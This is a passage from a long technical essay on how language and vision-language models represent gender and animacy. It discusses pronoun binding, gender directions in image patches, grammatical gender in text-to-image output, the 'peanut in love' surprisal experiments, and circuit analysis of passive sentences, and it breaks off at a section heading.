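| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96.4%, 78.0% | 97.6%, 84.5% | 85.5%, 83.5% |

Llama scored very well on "they" but badly on "he" and "she" when the text had two people, so it was probably answering "they" in most cases. That answer is safe because "they" can refer to anyone, and in a text with a technician and a customer it can also be plural. Qwen 7B seems to have tended to answer "he" instead. Only the largest of the three models did reasonably well with all three pronouns, so it would be the best model to search for binding, but the full search covered only smaller models.

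Newer models are much better at understanding "they". Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 model configurations to sort uses of "they" from Reddit comments into the three kinds. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators with a background in English. One person scored 95.7%. Kimi K3 was significantly worse at specific "they" than at plural "they", though not significantly worse than the better human annotators. But the task only requires working out how many people "they" refers to, and a model can do that without representing anyone's gender.

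There is also evidence that models add gender where a text gives none. *ProText* (2026) tested two models on tasks such as summarising and rewriting texts, some of which used "they" or no pronouns. It found that both models were especially prone to assigning people a gender when there were no explicit cues. The models can't have copied that gender from a pronoun in the text. It could come from a concept of who usually does what, or from associations with the other words in the text.

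A more direct test would use a text about a mother who goes by "they", so that the description conveys female gender without the pronoun doing so. Researchers could copy the binding subspace from this text into a text about a technician referred to as "he". If the subspace holds only the pronoun, the model should switch to "they" and otherwise treat the technician as before. If it also holds gender, the model should become more likely to say that the technician could be somebody's grandmother.

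## Images: does a gender direction learned from words apply to pictures?

Pictures are a harder transfer test for a gender direction than new words or a second language, because pictures contain no pronouns or articles.

The test requires a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A connecting network converts these lists into the format of word embeddings, and a language model then processes them along with the question's tokens. Researchers can therefore apply a direction computed from words to the activation of a patch.

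Wording can still influence the results, because these models learn from captioned pictures. *LatentLens* (2026) found that the activations of image patches often resemble those of words related to the picture, even when the image encoder had learned without text. Pictures also have their own conventions, such as pink clothes for girls.

### Workers of unknown gender

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of people in 15 occupations without showing their gender, for instance by hiding their faces. When asked to describe the pictures, three of the four models almost always used neutral terms like "the person". When told to guess "male" or "female" in one word, all four mostly answered "male". They did so for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

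The researchers compared the models' internal representation of each image patch with lists of female words ("woman", "she", "sister") and male words, and scored the balance of female and male words among the 20 nearest. In an empty kitchen, the score was close to zero. Adding a man or a woman moved the score in the expected direction where the person stood. Randomly reassigning the words' gender labels removed 98% of the signal. Closeness to gendered words therefore carries information about visible people.

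The score also responds to visual conventions. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score, and a pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's male score. Pink clothes are at most weak evidence of the wearer's gender, much as "nurse" is weak evidence compared with "sister".

### Removing the word direction

In one of the models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Marin-Llobet and colleagues took the difference between the average embeddings of the female and male words and scaled it to length 1. They removed this direction from the activation of every patch at layer 16 and left the activations of the question unchanged. They then asked the model for a one-word guess again, using 20 pictures for each of seven occupations, including these five.

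| Occupation | "Female" before | "Female" after | Fewer "female" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% | 7 |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% | 4 |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% | 2 |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% | 3 |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The word-based score also fell by 60% to 90% for the female-leaning occupations, but this is almost guaranteed because the edit removes the difference that the score measures. The answers are better evidence because the method doesn't force them to change.

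With 20 pictures, however, each answer is worth five percentage points. Even if no picture switched from "male" to "female", an exact sign test gives p = 0.016 for nurses and 0.125 for preschool teachers. The drop for librarians is only two pictures. All four changes are in the same direction, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but their sizes are very uncertain.

A bigger problem is that "male" is the model's usual answer. Any edit that damaged the patches might make the model default to "male", just as the small model of Bushnaq and colleagues defaulted to "his" when they removed the pathway from "princess". The results for the firefighters don't rule this out, because the model already called all of them male. The researchers report no control in which they removed a different direction. A random direction would be a weak control because it would probably remove very little from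 each activation. A better control would remove the difference between two other words, such as "old" and "young", at a strength that changed the activations as much as the gender edit did.

The researchers did use a random control in a second experiment, where they added a direction instead of removing one. But they computed this direction from pictures, by subtracting the average activation for visibly male people from the average for visibly female people. They added it to the models' activations for 30 pictures from each of three occupations that the models usually labelled male. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% as they increased the strength. In a second model, LLaVA, it reached about 97% before larger additions began to spoil the output. A random direction of the same length changed the share by only a few percentage points.

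This is good evidence that the patches influence the answer through something specific to the two groups of pictures, but it doesn't show that the word direction does the same. The researchers don't claim that the two directions are identical, and they don't report how similar they are.

### The word "female" or the person in the picture

The model had to answer in words, so the edit may have changed which word it was about to produce without changing how it represented the person. Marin-Llobet and colleagues edited only the patches, whereas Ahmad and colleagues changed the activation just before the output. But attention carries information from the patches to the place where the model answers, and that information could just make the model more likely to answer "female". Marin-Llobet and colleagues' main word list includes "female" and "male", the two permitted answers, so if they used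 it to compute the direction, the direction partly consists of the difference between those answers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) makes a related distinction between features that mainly analyse the input and features that mainly affect the output.

Adding the picture direction in late layers had no effect, which suggests that the direction does not act directly on the output. This is weak evidence because activations are several times larger in late layers, so the same addition is smaller relative to them. Changes made to the image patches in late layers also have few layers left to affect the answer.

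Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that the removal experiment rules out the explanation that their score detects associated vocabulary, such as "scrubs" and "classroom", which the model ignores when it answers. If the effect is real, the experiment does rule this out, but the model could be using those associations to answer. Nobody in these pictures has a visible gender, so the direction may affect a guess based on scrubs without being involved in recognising a woman.

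A better test would use questions whose answers are not gendered words. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) did something similar for spatial relations in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used a text-only language model to compute a direction from words for spatial relations, then added it to the image patches in a vision-language model built from that language model. Accuracy on spatial questions rose from 76.0% to 78.7%, and to 83.3% when they added the direction to the question's tokens instead. Promoting one answer could not easily produce such gains, because the right answer varies between pictures. But the gain from editing only the patches is small, four questions out of 150.

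Researchers could show the model a man and a woman side by side and ask whether the woman is on the left or the right. They would then swap the two people's components along the gender direction learned from words. If the answer switched sides, the swap could not have worked just by making the word "female" more likely, since neither "left" nor "right" is a gendered word. If the model also described their clothes and hair correctly after the swap, that would suggest the direction represents each person's gender and not just a general association with the scene.

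### From grammatical gender to a face

Text-to-image models work in the opposite direction, so their output is a picture instead of a word. *Beyond Content* tested whether a noun's grammatical gender affects who appears in the picture. It used 40 nouns in each of five languages (French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish), all with a grammatical gender that conflicts with the stereotype. For example, French "une sentinelle" (a guard) is feminine, and German "der Wildfang" (the tomboy) is masculine. The researchers put each noun into four prompts and compared the results with those from English and Chinese translations, for a total of 28,800 pictures. Three vision-language models labelled the people as male or female, and at least two had to agree.

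The table gives averages over the five languages, leaving out pictures labelled neither male nor female.

| Image model | Men, masculine nouns: English, original language | Women, feminine nouns: English, original language |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 14%, 82% | 22%, 36% |
| Ideogram 3 | 14%, 68% | 32%, 42% |
| DALL-E 3 | 40%, 71% | 49%, 35% |
| All three | 23%, 74% | 35%, 38% |

Masculine nouns produced more images of men than their English translations did in all 15 combinations of language and model. Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect, and in DALL-E 3 they produced fewer images of women. The average effect of feminine nouns was larger when the comparison was with Chinese, where the share of women rose from 20% to 38%. The researchers suggest that developers have done more to reduce gender bias in English, but they cannot test this.

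Grammatical gender can affect the face an image model draws because a noun's gender usually matches that of the person it describes. Captions with "une actrice" mostly accompany pictures of women, and those with "un acteur" mostly pictures of men. During training, a model can learn to draw women after feminine articles and endings, and then do the same for "une sentinelle", which is feminine whether the guard is a man or a woman. In the two-number example, "actrice" is at (1, 1) and "sentinelle" at (0, 1), so a direction of (1, 1) gives the guard a partly female score.

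Spelling can have a similar effect. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tried the German form "Jurist*in", which writers use to include lawyers of any gender. It sometimes changed the person in the image from a man to a woman, but usually not from a woman to a man. The text encoder splits the word into "Jurist", the star and the feminine ending, and the researchers think the ending dominates.

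### How much of the effect is grammar

The choice of nouns in *Beyond Content* makes the effect of grammar hard to measure. Every noun's grammatical gender conflicts with its stereotype, so a model that processed the noun poorly and drew its default person instead of the stereotype could seem to be following grammar. If that default is usually a man, masculine nouns would appear to have a large effect and feminine nouns almost none, which roughly matches the paper's results.

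The averages allow a rough estimate of grammar's effect. In English, the translations of the feminine nouns produced 65% men and those of the masculine nouns 23%, a 42-point difference that reflects the stereotypes. In the original languages, the feminine nouns produced 62% men and the masculine ones 74%, a 12-point difference in the other direction. If the models had lost the nouns' meaning entirely, the two groups should have come out equal without grammar's effect, so grammar would account for 12 points; if they had kept it fully, grammar would account for the whole 54-point swing. The true effect is probably between these estimates and is unlikely to be zero.

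"Grammar" here also includes the other words in the prompts that agree with the noun. One German template has "ihre Aufgabe" (her task) for feminine nouns and "seine Aufgabe" (his task) for masculine ones. These possessives could lead a model to draw a woman or a man even if it ignored the noun's gender. Some translations are also poor matches. French "commérage" means the activity of gossiping, whereas "a gossip" in an English prompt for a portrait means a person. The list also includes "un sage-femme" (a midwife), which should be "une sage-femme".

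Friedrich and colleagues found no clear link between a language's use of grammatical gender and the amount of bias in more than 1.8 million pictures from five models. But they measured bias as the distance from an even split,

average of |share of women − 0.5|

which does not register direction. Masculine grammar could reduce this measure for nurses by adding men while increasing it for engineers. A more relevant result concerns prompts that describe a job without naming it, as in "a person who manages finances for others". The word for "person" is feminine in all the gendered languages they tested, such as German "eine Person", yet in two of the models most occupations still produced more men than women. Feminine agreement may have had some influence, but it was not enough to make most of the people women.

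### A shared representation or a learned translation

Both lines of research show that gender information can pass between words and pictures, but this doesn't require a single representation of gender. An image model could represent feminine agreement in its text encoder and separately learn to draw a woman when that representation is present.

In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed gender directions in a text encoder from biographies of men and women in the same profession. They then used these directions to shift the encoding of prompts like "a photo of a person who works as a psychologist", and the people in the pictures became more evenly divided between men and women. But the biographies still contained names and pronouns, and their gender labels came from the pronouns, so a direction for "she"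 and "he" could have changed the pictures without representing anything else about gender.

Models can also represent the same thing along different directions in words and pictures. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied models that place pictures and captions in one common space. It trained separate sparse autoencoders on the pictures and the captions and compared the features for 65 kinds of object. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine distance of 0.511, or a similarity of about 0.49. The study did not test gender, and Qwen2-VL-7B is a different kind of model. But suppose Qwen's picture and word directions for gender were equally far apart. For an activation lying along the picture direction, removing the word direction would then reduce the component along the picture direction by only about a quarter (0.49² ≈ 0.24). Removing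 the word direction could therefore affect the model's answers while leaving most of the gender information from the picture in place.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained a probe on pictures of visibly male and female people, and at layer 16 it identified gender with 94.5% accuracy. Applying this probe before and after removing the word direction would show how much its accuracy depends on that direction. So far they have compared the probe only with their word-based score, on the pictures of unknown gender, and found a correlation of 0.52.

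Words and pictures also had different effects in the model's later layers. The female association of an occupation such as "nurse" or "florist" grew stronger towards the output when the model was given only the occupation's name, but weakened when it was given a picture of such a worker.

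## A peanut in love: animacy of the kind and animacy of the individual

Peanuts are inanimate as a kind, but a story can contain a peanut that sings and falls in love. The words that usually accompany "peanut", such as "salted" and "butter", suggest that it is inanimate, even though the story presents this individual as animate. Talking objects are therefore a conflict case for animacy, as "Mädchen" is for gender. However, most research on animacy in language models has dealt with kinds.

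### A scale from caves to animals

Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, computed an animacy direction for two older models, BERT and GPT-2. Li began with 50 common nouns each for animals, people and objects such as "cave" and "rock", and added 31 forms of the personal pronouns. For each word, Li averaged the activations from up to 30 sentences and then took a difference of means at every layer:

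a = mean(animals) − mean(objects)

A word's animacy score is its position along this line.

In BERT, animals scored above people and people above objects at every layer. GPT-2 gave the same order in all layers but the last, though the gap between animals and people was often too small to be significant. Human ratings follow this order too. In a survey, 1,500 English speakers rated animals above people on being alive and on being likely to move. Grammar has a different order, with people above animals and pronouns above nouns. In Li's experiment, pronouns scored below nouns for people, contrary to the grammatical order, and the difference was significant in most of BERT's layers and in four of GPT-2's.

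Li takes the match with human ratings as support for using such directions to measure how people perceive animacy. But Li compared only the order of the groups with human ratings, not the scores of individual words. The order also depends partly on which groups define the direction. Suppose an activation has one number for animacy and another for topic, with wildlife at 1 and society at −1. Animals are at (1, 1), people at (1, −1) and objects at (−1, 0). People and animals are equally animate here, but a is (2, 1), so animals score 3, people 1 and objects −2 (before scaling). If people had defined the direction instead of animals, it would be (2, −1), and people would score 3 and animals 1.

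GPT-2's pronouns give another reason for caution. Subject forms like "I" generally scored as more animate than other forms, even though "I" and "me" refer to the same person. From the third layer to the eleventh, "I" probably scored highest of all the words. Gregorio and colleagues found that animate nouns more often name the one who acts, so a direction fitted to animals and caves may partly measure grammatical role.

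Ordinary probes for animacy can score almost perfectly. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports scores for the animacy of a sentence's subject and object at each word position, and many are above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In some of the models, the score for the object stayed near 0.5 until the object appeared and then jumped to 1. We would expect this if the probe reads the animacy of the noun's kind from the noun. These results don't show how the probe would classify a peanut that a story describes as having feelings.

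### Why typical sentences are not enough

In *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023), Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle first tested typical animacy, using pairs of sentences such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork". A model got a pair right if it gave the sensible sentence a higher probability. The ten models were versions of GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA with 117 million to 30 billion parameters. On active sentences, the models scored above 80%, and some did better than human annotators. On passive ones ("Lisa was kissed by the boys" or "by the blouses"), the models scored about 80%, compared with 86% for people.

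A model can get these right by learning which nouns go with which verbs. "Book" is seldom the subject of "cleaned", and "blouses" is seldom the subject of "kiss". The model doesn't need information about the particular book, or even a general category of animate things.

Having such a category would not settle the question either. Hanna and colleagues mention a 1990 experiment in which the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on sentences in an artificial language. Its representations of animate and inanimate things formed separate clusters. So a network can sort nouns by animacy from their patterns of use alone, much as the models trained on artificial French sorted nouns by gender.

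### The experiments on people

The peanut comes from *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (Nieuwland and Van Berkum, 2006). The study measured the N400, a negative swing in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Every content word produces an N400, and it is larger when the word is harder to relate to what came before.

In the first experiment, Dutch speakers listened to short stories about a woman talking to a man or to an object. In one story, a psychotherapist receives a visit from a sailor with emotional problems. In the other version, a yacht replaces the sailor. At the first mention, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor". The difference was no longer significant in the third sentence or the fifth.

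The listeners had not fully adjusted by the third sentence, though. The verb just before the noun, as in "consoled the yacht", still produced a larger response in the stories about objects, at least in a slightly later time window. This difference had also disappeared by the fifth sentence.

The second experiment tested whether a story could make an impossible description easier to process than a normal one. In the story, a woman sees a peanut dancing with a smile on his face and singing about a girl he has just met. In the critical sentence, listeners heard that the peanut was either "in love" or "salted". "In love" produced the smaller N400, even though real peanuts are often salted and never in love.

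Nieuwland and Van Berkum concluded that people do not first work out what a sentence would mean on its own and then adjust it to the story. One explanation is that listeners build a situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes, in which this peanut has feelings. In *Adaptation to Animacy Violations during Listening Comprehension*, Boudewyn, Blalock and colleagues (2019) later studied the process in English, using four-sentence stories whose main characters were objects. Their listeners also adapted quickly.

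### Surprisal in place of brain responses

Language models have no N400, but they do give every possible next word a probability. Researchers convert this probability into surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | the preceding words)

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits. Earlier studies had found that words with higher surprisal tend to produce a larger N400, so Hanna and colleagues could run the same stories through their models. They translated the Dutch stories into English and added English stories from Boudewyn and colleagues.

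| Experiment | Words compared | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "sailor" or "oar", at the first, third and fifth mention | No difference from the third mention | No difference at the third mention only in the largest models |
| Context | A strange, talkative diamond is "foolish" or "valuable" | "Foolish" is easier | "Foolish" is less surprising on average in every model |
| Adaptation | "smile", then "amazed", said of a fellow or a peanut | Response to the peanut story drops sharply | Gap between the stories shrinks in larger models but remains |

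The repetition experiment is the weakest evidence for a representation of the individual. Transformers have attention heads that copy words from earlier in the text, so a model may give "oar" a high probability at the third mention because the word has already appeared twice. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with four Dutch models, all four still showed a significant difference between object and person at the fifth mention.

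The context experiment avoids this problem, because neither "foolish" nor "valuable" has appeared in the story. In over 90% of the 60 stories, the larger models gave the word that suited the story a higher probability than the other word. Given only "The diamond was quite", models gave words like "valuable" a higher probability. The result was the same in a second set of 120 English stories, such as one where a peanut wins the lottery and the two possible words are "elated" and "salted".

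In the adaptation experiment, the two critical words differ, so a fall in surprisal from "smile" to "amazed" could mean only that "amazed" is easier to predict. Comparing the two stories is more useful. Surprisal fell slightly for the peanut but stayed level or rose for the fellow, which suggests that the models were responding to evidence about the peanut and not just to having more text.

Larger models behaved more like people, but Hanna and colleagues warn against concluding that they process animacy more as humans do. Strong models often predict text better than human readers do, and in these stories low surprisal matches the human pattern. A general ability to predict the next word could therefore produce the same trend.

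### Chairs that speak

A six-sentence story about a diamond contains many words that suit a person. To find out how little context would do, Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The chair spoke and began to", combining 181 nouns for objects with 191 verbs that normally need a living subject. They compared the model's predictions for the next word after three beginnings:

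- O, the test sentence: "The chair spoke and began to"
- I, the inanimate reference: "The chair began to"
- A, the animate reference: "The woman began to", or the same with another word for a person

Their measure, animacy divergence, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for A and those for O:

D(A‖O) = Σ p_A(w) log( p_A(w) / p_O(w) )

The sum covers every possible next word w. It is zero if the model makes the same predictions for the speaking chair as for the person, and it is larger when words that are likely after "The woman began to" are unlikely after "The chair spoke and began to".

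In every model, adding the verb brought the predictions closer to those for a person. They ended up closer to the person than to the ordinary chair in the OPT models and, only barely, in the LLaMA models. These are averages, and individual sentences varied widely. For "The kilt commented and started to", the most likely continuations included "walk" and "laugh". For "The telephone sighed and began to", the top continuation was "ring", and a dime that had "retired" was likely to be described as "rare" or "valuable".

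Verbs for mental or social acts, such as "think" or "marry", had a somewhat stronger effect than physical ones such as "walk". Hanna and colleagues suggest that this is because objects often perform physical acts in metaphors (a flame may dance) but seldom marry. The effect also varied by noun, but human ratings of how animate or concrete the nouns were did not explain the variation. If the models were weighing the verb against information about the kind of thing the noun names, we might expect the ratings to matter, although all the nouns had low animacy ratings.

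A simpler explanation is that the model ignored the chair, because "spoke and began to" suggests a human action whatever comes before it. Hanna and colleagues therefore also tried "After it spoke, the chair began to", which puts the chair right before "began to". The predictions still moved towards those for a person, but by less, and no model's predictions ended up closer to those for the person than to those for the ordinary chair.

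This version moves the verb and also adds "it", a pronoun for things, which might not refer to the chair. Comparing this version with "After speaking, the chair began to" would show how much of the weakening came from the pronoun. In either version, the shift shows that the chair's usual associations do not completely determine the prediction, but not that the model has assigned any new property to the chair.

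### What an average of words can do

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, asked whether the effect found in people requires a situation model. They used the 60 original Dutch stories and distinguished two results. In a reduction, the story shrinks or removes the usual advantage of "salted" over "in love". In a reversal, "in love" becomes easier than "salted". Nieuwland and Van Berkum found a reversal in people.

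They tested six Dutch language models and, for comparison, three sets of word vectors, which are fixed embeddings like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues. To see how well a word fitted the story, they averaged the vectors of all the words before it and measured the distance from that average:

distance = 1 − (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

Here v is the vector for "salted" or "in love", and c is the average of the vectors for the preceding words. Averaging discards word order and who did what. A story in which the woman danced and sang while the peanut watched would give the same average if it used the same words. The method therefore cannot represent this particular peanut as animate.

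The table gives the t statistic, which is the average difference between the two kinds of ending divided by the standard error of that difference. It is negative when endings like "salted" fitted better and positive when endings like "in love" did.

| System | Last sentence alone | Full story | Significant reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | −9.91 | 6.11 | Yes |
| GPT-2 Large | −10.1 | 5.65 | Yes |
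| GPT-Neo 125M | −10.3 | −0.77 | No |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | −9.62 | 0.47 | No |
| BERTje | −5.99 | 0.79 | No |
| RobBERT | −7.67 | 2.32 | No |
| Word vectors, COW | −4.45 | 6.78 | Yes |
| Word vectors, Combined | −3.48 | 4.82 | Yes |
| Word vectors, fastText | −1.96 | 1.68 | No |

All nine systems showed the reduction. Only the two GPT-2 models and two of the three sets of word vectors showed the full reversal, although RobBERT's result would have been significant without the correction for multiple tests. Size does not explain the pattern among the language models, since GPT-Neo 1.3B is larger than either GPT-2 model but did not show the full reversal. Michaelov and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about model design, because the models also differed in their training text and vocabulary.

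The success of the word vectors is the result that most weakens the inference from surprisal that a language model represents the peanut. "Dancing", "smile", "singing" and "crazy" are closer to "in love" than to "salted", and that is apparently enough to produce the effect. *A Model of Online Temporal-Spatial Integration for Immediacy and Overrule* (Uchida, Lair and colleagues, 2021) had already reproduced the peanut effect, but it used vectors that also drew on the links between Wikipedia pages, and it tested only the peanut story. Michaelov and colleagues obtained the effect across 60 stories with vectors from text alone.

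They claim only that this experiment is weaker evidence for situation models in people than most researchers had thought, not that people lack them. Similarly, association is enough to produce the reversal, but GPT-2 may produce it another way. GPT-2 has access to word order, and it could have used a representation of the peanut or a much cruder one of the story's general mood.

Swapping the roles in the stories would help to tell these apart. In one version the peanut would sing about a girl, and in the other the girl would sing about a peanut, with the wording kept as similar as possible. Both would then continue "The peanut was". Word vectors should favour "in love" about equally in both, while a model that tracks who is singing should favour it much more in the first.

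### The peanut's pronoun

The pronouns in the stories are another surface cue. In the English versions, the peanut has a smile on "his" face, and the diamond says that "he" likes to eat erasers. English writers normally call a peanut "it", so "he" alone is strong evidence that this peanut is unusual. The short sentences of Hanna and colleagues lack this cue, since the main version has no pronoun and the version with one uses "it". The predictions still shifted towards those for a person, so some adaptation can happen without "he", but the pronoun may account for part of the much clearer effect in the stories.

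The Dutch pronoun "hij" ("he") is a weaker cue to animacy than the English "he" because it is also the normal pronoun for many objects. In the Dutch study *When a Stone Tries to Climb up a Slope*, speakers described animations in which a figure such as a stone or a boy scout pushed others away. "Hij duwt ze weg" could mean "he pushes them away" or "it pushes them away". "Pinda" ("peanut") can likewise take "hij" in a recipe. The pronoun therefore contributes less to the reversals that Michaelov and colleagues found in Dutch than it might to the English results. Hanna and colleagues also repeated their context experiment in Dutch and got much the same result as in English.

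In Dutch, the use of pronouns can still depend on the animacy of the individual. Speakers in the animation study used more pronouns for figures that moved as if they were alive, whether the figure was a stone or a boy scout. But whether the figure became the subject of the sentence depended on whether its kind is usually animate, not on how it moved. A model trained on enough Dutch could learn both patterns.

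Some researchers use pronouns to measure how far a text treats a thing as a person. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, hide the word for the thing and have a language model fill the gap. The score, as *AI as We Describe It* (2025) sets it out in a study of public writing about AI and health, is

score = log( P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns) )

A score of zero means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. The scores agree with human judgements of anthropomorphism, but the method hides the noun whose usual animacy conflicts with the story. This could be useful for the peanut experiments. If the score with "peanut" hidden predicted the preference for "in love" as well as the full story did, the models would probably be relying on the surrounding words and ignoring that the character is a peanut.

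### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old and small by current standards. In *Animate, or Inanimate, That Is the Question for Large Language Models*, Pucci, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2025) tested English versions of the Dutch stories on seven later models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and two models from Mistral. The researchers could not get probabilities from some of these models, so they asked each one to rate its own surprise from 0 to 30.

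The ratings followed the human pattern. GPT-4 gave a rating of 27 when a museum visitor asked a map for directions, and 6 later in the story, when the map joked that he had seen enough art for ten years. Across the stories, the ratings for objects and people started far apart and converged, but as in the earlier study, the difference disappeared only in the largest models. Pucci and colleagues also reproduced the context experiment, and they argue that the falling ratings show more than a response to individual words.

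This goes further than the results allow, since word vectors alone can produce a reduction and even a reversal. The ratings are also a different kind of evidence from surprisal. A model may rate a talking map as unsurprising because it recognises the text as a cartoon, which is sensible but is weak evidence of how the model represents the map. The ratings may not be independent of each other either. Mixtral, one of the Mistral models, justified a rating of 7 by referring to "the previous answer", so part of the decline could come from models lowering an earlier rating.

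Scores on ordinary sentences suggest that questioning a model gives different results from measuring its probabilities. On the passive pairs with "boys" and "blouses", the smaller models that Pucci and colleagues questioned scored about 20 points below people, while the older models whose probabilities Hanna and colleagues measured scored only about 6 points below.

*Beyond Binary Animacy*, by a different Li and two colleagues, includes GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several Gemini models, but it concerns ordinary nouns in relative clauses. Among the models whose surprisal it measured, DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of the smallest GPT-2, came closest to human preferences. This is another reason not to equate size with human-like treatment of animacy.

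Current models would probably pass the peanut test, since they can write whole stories about peanuts in love. Passing would leave the same uncertainty as before, because surprisal and ratings both measure a model's output. Hanna and colleagues say that their experiments cannot show how the models achieve their results. A model could adapt to the peanut by moving its representation of the peanut along an animacy direction, or by passing information from "singing" and "crazy" directly to its prediction of the next word.

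### Probing one peanut

A probe could distinguish these possibilities, but existing animacy probes are of little help. Li averaged each word over many sentences to remove what was particular to any one of them. Gregorio and colleagues trained classifiers to label each noun in its own sentence, but took the labels from a dictionary-like database in which each sense has one fixed animacy class. Imaginary beings are classed as animate there, so a dragon is animate in every text, while a peanut is inanimate even if it sings. A classifier that correctly recognised the singing peanut as animate would therefore be marked wrong.

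Other work has labelled the animacy of individuals. According to Hanna and colleagues, researchers building animacy detection tools have recognised since at least 2015 that a character's animacy can change during a story, and in 2020 one group used BERT to detect passages that treat inanimate things as living. These tools use models to label text, but they don't show what the models represent when they process it.

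The missing experiment is to fit an animacy direction on ordinary people and objects, then apply it unchanged to each mention of "peanut" in the story. If the score stayed at the inanimate end while "in love" became likely, the model would be adapting without changing this measure of the peanut. If the score rose with each mention, that would be better evidence than surprisal that the model represents this peanut as animate. But attention could have carried information from words like "singing", which normally describe people, into the activation of "peanut". The probe might then be responding to the words around "peanut" in this story.

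Adding a second peanut would remove much of this ambiguity. Before the words "in love" or "salted", the original story has only one object that behaves like a person, so a probe that responded only to the story's overall tone could also score the peanut as animate. If the singing peanut sat down beside an ordinary one that had fallen out of a bag, both mentions of "peanut" would follow the same singing and dancing. A probe that responded only to the tone, or only to the noun, would score them about equally. The probe should score one as animate and the other as it normally scores peanuts only if the model has connected the singing with the right peanut.

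Even that would not show that the model uses the difference. To test that, researchers would have to swap the two peanuts' components along the direction and check whether the predictions "in love" and "salted" swapped too. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* prepares for this kind of intervention by tracing circuits for ordinary nouns.

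## Passive sentences: which parts of a model carry animacy

When a passive sentence breaks off after "by the", a model must predict who or what is responsible. After "The victim was examined by the", the next word is probably a person, such as "doctor". After "The victim was blinded by the", it could easily be a thing, such as "light". *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, by Samuele Punzo, Giovanni Cinà and Sandro Pezzelle, uses pairs like this to find which components of a model produce the difference in its predictions. It uses the same search method that Veloso and Schütze applied to "sister" and "nurse".

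### Examined or blinded

Punzo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 propose ten groups of words. Each group had 20 nouns for the person or thing acted on, 10 verbs that suggest a human agent and 10 that suggest an inanimate cause. Combining them gave 20,000 pairs of unfinished sentences. The researchers removed implausible sentences and words that some of the models split into several tokens, which left 9,532 pairs.

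Many words could follow "by the", so they compiled two lists of about 500 nouns each. One has words for people, such as "officer", "farmer" and "author". The other has words for events, natural phenomena, states, artefacts, substances and objects. A model's score for a sentence x is

score(x) = average logit of the people words − average logit of the thing words

where a logit is the number a model gives a word before converting it into a probability. A model passes a pair if its score is positive after the verb that suggests a person and negative after the other verb.

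The researchers tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each passed between 45% and 50% of the pairs. A model that guessed both signs at random would pass 25%, but one that ignored the verb would pass none, since it would give both sentences the same score. So the verb matters, though the pass rate is a poor measure of how much. A model that scored 2.0 after "examined" and 0.3 after "blinded" would fail the pair despite a large difference in the right direction.

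Some failures may also come from incorrect labels. "The program was encrypted by the" is labeled as a sentence that should continue with a thing, although people encrypt programs. All four models passed the pair that contrasts "encrypted" with "reviewed", but their scores for the two sentences differed by only 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 3.4 to 4.5 for a robe that was "tailored" or "faded".

The rest of the study uses only the pairs that each model passed, so it describes how the models produce the expected contrast but cannot explain why they fail on the other half.

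### Finding the circuit

Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections using 500 pairs with a clear difference and tested the resulting circuits on the remaining pairs. For the test, they ran the model on the "blinded" sentence but gave the circuit's connections the values they had in the "examined" sentence:

faithfulness = (s_patched − s_blinded) / (s_examined − s_blinded)

Here, s is the score. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone moves the score all the way to its value for "examined", and 0 means it has no effect. The researchers kept adding connections until faithfulness reached 0.85.

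| Model | Connections in the circuit | Faithfulness | After removing the top 20 | After removing the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.862 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.879 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.856 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

Qwen's circuit contains 1.74% of the model's connections, compared with 7% to 13% for the other models' circuits. But Qwen has far more connections in total, so its circuit still has more than Gemma's or GPT-2's. Random circuits of the same size recovered almost nothing, and repeating the search with different pairs gave largely the same connections. The circuits are therefore real and stable, but larger than those earlier studies found for tasks such as comparing numbers.

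### Removing twenty connections

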